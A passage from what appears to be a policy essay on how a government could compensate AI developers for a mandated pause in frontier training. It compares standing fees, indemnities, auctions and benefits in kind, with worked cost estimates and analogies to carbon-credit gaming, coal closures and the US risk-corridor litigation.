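| Closure auction | Taxpayers | A winning bid, once the government decides on a long halt | Chips that were already idle or obsolete | Returning to frontier training, or selling the chips to someone who will use them for it |
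| Benefits in kind | Customers, by continuing to buy existing models | The start of the pause | Any model that is itself dangerous | Secret training, or training on customers' data |

Because the halt would be compulsory, a standing fee would in effect pay developers to be ready for it. Once a year, inspectors could order each developer to stop a training run within a day, account for its chips and restart. The AI Futures Project recommends piloting its proposed rules for slowing development before they are needed, and a fee could pay for that. But a fee of $750 million a year would cost taxpayers $15 billion over 20 years even if the government never ordered a pause. California's regulator saw little reason to raise fees for calls that were rarely made, and a legislature might well cut the AI fee for the same reason.

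Apart from administration, a fixed indemnity costs nothing until there is a pause. The law would set a rate, say 75% of the research computing bills a developer can't escape, much as livestock laws set a rate for culled animals. A developer that found and reported a dangerous ability in its own model would still be paid, because withholding the money would penalize the reporting that the law depends on.

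An auction suits a halt that may last for decades. Germany used auctions to pay the owners of hard-coal plants to close them, taking the cheapest bids first. But there are far fewer frontier AI developers than coal plants, and bidders who know they have few competitors will ask for nearly the maximum price. The cheapest offers would also come from developers that had fallen behind. Buying out a struggling company for $5 billion does little for safety if the leader, which might want $200 billion, keeps developing AI. An auction that paid owners to shut down data-centre capacity would work better, because more companies own data centres than develop frontier AI.

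Benefits in kind, such as permission to keep selling existing models, need the least public money. The AI Futures Project's simplest pause would give developers that permission if they agreed not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on records of customers' use. Otherwise, a friendly customer could produce training data and sell it back to them. Auditors with the same access as a senior employee would check compliance. The group admits that developers could still stockpile data for use after the pause, and that their staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

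The government could also penalize a company heavily by taking away its right to keep selling. By the rough estimate for Anthropic, the company would lose about $28 billion in profit if it couldn't sell for six months, while it would receive only about $5 billion from a 75% indemnity for a training pause. The threat is less useful in a full shutdown because developers would already have stopped selling.

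### Pricing an indemnity

The following example prices the fixed indemnity. Its numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the limits work.

Suppose a six-month pause in the law's first year would leave developers with $20 billion in unavoidable research computing bills, roughly the earlier estimate for the whole industry. The same pause in the third year would leave them with $60 billion, of which only $12 billion comes from contracts signed before the cut-off date. The indemnity pays 75%, and the chance of a pause is 5% in any year. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

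| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' unavoidable costs if there is a pause | 20 | 60 |
| Payment with no limits | 15 | 45 |
| Payment with a total cap of 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Payment with a cut-off date | 15 | 9 |
| Expected cost that year with no limits | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Expected cost that year with the cap | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Expected cost that year with the cut-off date | 0.75 | 0.45 |

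The expected cost is the payment multiplied by the 5% chance of making it. Nobody knows the true probability, and at 20% every figure in the last three rows would be four times as high. A longer pause would cost more. If the bills continued at the same rate, a two-year pause without limits would cost $60 billion even from the first year, so the law would have to specify how many months it covers.

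A cap on total compensation protects the budget but can lead developers to inflate their claims to get a larger share. Say two developers each have a claim of $30 billion and the cap is $20 billion, so each gets $10 billion. If one of them rents more chips and doubles its claim to $60 billion, it gets $13.3 billion and its rival only $6.7 billion. Giving each developer its own ceiling, based on what it had spent before the cut-off date, would be better. A developer that had reached its ceiling would get no extra compensation for adding chips, so the indemnity would work like the lump sum that Miceli and Segerson describe.

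The cut-off date is cheaper still, but the promise gradually covers less. In the third year, developers would bear $51 billion of the $60 billion and would have little reason left to support the law. One compromise is to cover newer contracts only if they let the developer cancel on 90 days' notice when the government orders a pause. The developer would then owe three months' rent instead of six. The cloud company would lose the other three months' rent unless it found another tenant, and would presumably charge more for taking that risk.

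A levy on developers' spending on research computing could fund these payments. If developers spend $80 billion a year, a levy of about 1% would cover the first year's expected cost of $750 million. But if a pause came after one year, the fund would hold $750 million and need $15 billion. The government would have to lend it almost all of that money, and a levy of the same size would take about 20 years to repay the loan.

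### Would a promise buy cooperation?

Supporters of payment can argue that it would lead to fewer lawsuits, less lobbying against the pause law and earlier reports of danger. The evidence for these benefits is uneven.

Germany's settlement with its nuclear operators shows that payment can end lawsuits, at least when the government makes the companies drop their cases before it pays them. An AI indemnity could carry the same condition, but a developer's waiver would not bind its suppliers, and a supplier, Hornbeck, got the 2010 drilling moratorium blocked. Musser's argument that a built-in claims procedure protects a law from being struck down is weaker support for promising payment. By Musser's account, only one court has ever invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. Payment also gives companies an amount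 to dispute, and Denmark is still deciding how much to pay its mink farmers six years after the cull.

The effect on lobbying depends on what companies think they would lose. A $5 billion indemnity would cover only about a twentieth of what Anthropic's shareholders would lose on paper if a pause cut the company's value by 10%. It might soften the opposition of a smaller developer that feared bankruptcy, but a rich developer would still have a strong financial reason to oppose a pause.

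Companies that have secured a payment also lobby to increase it. The California Large Energy Consumers Association, which represents big industrial users, backed PG&E's request for higher fees. It cited inflation and the risk of more frequent calls, although the regulator had seen only two. In its draft, the CPUC replied that the fees pay for a service to the grid and are not a subsidy for customers' power bills. AI developers could make similar arguments whenever the indemnity rate came up for review.

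The most valuable benefit is earlier reporting, which depends more on the size of the penalty than on the size of the payment. Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous ability in its new model, and a pause would cost it $25 billion in lost profit. If it reports the result, it receives a $5 billion indemnity and loses $20 billion overall. If it hides the result and inspectors find out, it loses the same $25 billion in profit, gets no indemnity and pays another $25 billion in penalties. The expected cost of hiding is therefore $50 billion multiplied by the chance of discovery, so the developer should report if that chance is above 40%.

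Without the indemnity, the threshold would be 50%, so the $5 billion helps. But dropping the indemnity and doubling the penalty to $50 billion would lower the threshold to 33%. A government could impose penalties that large by suspending the right to sell existing models, though it would still need inspectors who were likely to find hidden results.

A promise could even encourage false alarms. A developer that has fallen behind and is renting chips it doesn't need might welcome a pause that stops its rivals and pays 75% of its rent. The government should therefore order a pause only after its own testers have confirmed the danger.

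### Waste gas made for the money

Blume and colleagues argue that firms will build too much if the government promises to cover their losses. Chemical plants in Russia went further and made more of a pollutant to earn money by destroying it.

The plants produced two powerful greenhouse gases as waste. HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and some sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) escapes when factories make it for electrical equipment. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a UN climate treaty, a scheme called Joint Implementation (JI) let companies earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. A tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

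This made destroying waste very profitable. In mid-2011 a credit still sold for more than €10, so destroying a tonne of HFC-23 could earn about €117,000. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that factories under a sister scheme for developing countries destroyed HFC-23 for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. At that rate, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 would cost less than €11,700.

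Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss compared the plants' monitoring records with their past waste levels and with the forecasts in their original project plans. Two of the three Russian projects began with safeguards that removed the reward for making extra waste. In June 2011 the projects dropped those safeguards, retroactively from the start of 2010. *Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* (2015), which summarises the study, reports that waste of both gases jumped from the second quarter of 2011 to levels the plants had never reached. The third project had no safeguards, and its waste also rose once it could earn credits.

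The plants were mostly making more waste per tonne of product, rather than more product. At the plant in Perm, waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9%, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66% to 79% of all the credits they earned in the periods without safeguards.

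The strongest evidence that the credits caused the increase is that waste rose at all four plants just when it became profitable. But the records are poor. In some periods one project reported burning more HFC-23 than it had produced, so part of the increase may not have happened. Either way, the owners collected credits for it, and the auditing company didn't object. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) adds that 97% of JI credits were issued without international oversight. Russia had little reason to be strict, because the collapse of Soviet industry had already made its climate target easy to meet.

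The sister scheme's record is less damning overall. Carbon Pulse describes a study that found some HFC-23 projects under the scheme got too many credits and others too few, and that the two errors may have cancelled out. But it also found that some factories had raised production during the scheme's baseline years, 2001 to 2004. An AI developer could do the same if it knew which months would determine its indemnity.

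### Would AI developers do the same?

The Russian plants could earn more than ten times what they spent destroying the gas, but a developer with a 75% indemnity would lose 25 cents on every dollar of idle computing, so it would never rent chips just to leave them unused. The indemnity could still change a close decision about whether to rent. Suppose a developer is considering renting $1 billion of computing power that a pause would make useless. The promise is worth $37.5 million to it, or less than 4% of the price, if the chance of a pause is 5%, and $225 million if the chance is 30%.

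So the distortion is small while a pause seems remote and grows as it becomes more likely, just when the government least wants developers to expand. A cut-off date deals with this if it falls before companies know the terms. A levy also helps if it rises with the amount a developer has insured and with the risk of a pause, as premiums would with Kaplow's private insurers.

Firms relabelling what they already have may be a bigger danger than firms building more in order to claim for it. The Russian owners raised the share of waste in their output, a number in the payment formula that outsiders rarely checked. If the indemnity covered research computing but not the chips used to serve customers, a developer expecting a pause could move chips from customers to research for a month and claim for them. To prevent this, the law could base payment on the average split between the two uses over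 the year before the cut-off date, taken from records that auditors had seen at the time.

### Paying those who created the risk

Even a well-designed indemnity might outrage voters. In Arel-Bundock and Pelc's coal surveys, voters objected most to rewarding harmful industries. AI companies would probably get less sympathy than coal firms because they are newer and richer, and because a pause would follow evidence that one of them had built something dangerous.

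Officials who represent consumers already resist much smaller payments. The public advocate's office at California's utility commission called PG&E's 10% increase an unjust use of customers' money, even though PG&E wasn't asking for a larger budget. The Texas commission gave the AI data centre no payment.

A levy would meet part of the objection, because the industry would then insure itself and taxpayers would only lend. It would also help to exclude lost profits and to cover wages before rent, which voters might mind slightly less. But developers may pass the levy on to their customers, and voters who see a $15 billion transfer to AI companies on the news may not ask where the money came from. Benefits in kind avoid the problem almost entirely, since few people would regard permission to keep selling last year's model, for example, as a bailout.

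### Whether a later legislature would pay

The money would fall due just after the dangerous event that triggered the pause, when public anger would be greatest. Developers know this and will trust the promise less, especially as many respondents in the coal surveys approved of breaking a promise.

American health insurers have tested such a promise. In 2010 Congress promised to cover part of insurers' losses in a new market from 2014 to 2016. Later Congresses stopped the health department from using its funds for most of the payments. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the government still owed the money, about $12 billion. The law had stated plainly that the government "shall pay", and the insurers had already done their part. By then, some small insurers had gone out of business.

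An AI developer's position would be weaker before a pause than during one. Congress could repeal the promise while no payment was due, and a developer that had not yet stopped anything would struggle to show what it was owed. Congress would find it harder to cancel a signed contract with each developer, or to take back money already held by an independent trustee, than to repeal a clause in a statute. The standing fee is the safest design in this respect, because a developer is paid each year and would lose only future fees if Congress changed its mind.

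None of this guarantees speed, and a start-up might prefer a smaller payment that arrived within a month of the order.

### Money and the race

Developers may also care much less about idle chips than about being overtaken. If a company thinks building the most capable AI first would be worth $300 billion, and a pause would lower its chance of doing so by ten percentage points, the pause has an expected cost of $30 billion, not counting rent. A $5 billion indemnity would hardly change the company's decision.

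Stopping every American developer on the same day would ease each company's worry about domestic rivals, but it would affect them unequally. A leader a week from completing its next model would lose more than a competitor that had barely begun, and competitors could use the time to prepare. The government couldn't compensate the leader for its lost lead, because no official could say what the lead was worth. Inspectors could at least make sure that nobody trains in secret, which is probably what the leader fears most.

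Payment does even less about foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by only four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer, about a year, to catch up during a pause, because Chinese developers learn so much from American algorithms and from distillation, or training a model on the output of a better one. During a pause, they could keep copying the American models already on sale but would have no new ones to copy.

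The group gives several other reasons to pause alone. China might slow down too, because it also wants AI to be safe. American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so if they race ahead, China could soon steal the results. A pause would give the companies time to improve security. And if China came close to taking the lead, the United States could resume development. These arguments are plausible for a pause of a few months, but much less reassuring for one that lasts years, unless China has also agreed to stop.

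A government that wants AI development to be able to restart quickly has a reason to prefer the indemnity to an auction, because the indemnity helps developers keep their chips and staff together. But the AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement to halt collapsed, large stocks of unused computing power could allow a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Paying developers to keep their chips on standby would add to those stocks, so in a long international halt it may be safer to buy the chips and take them out of use.
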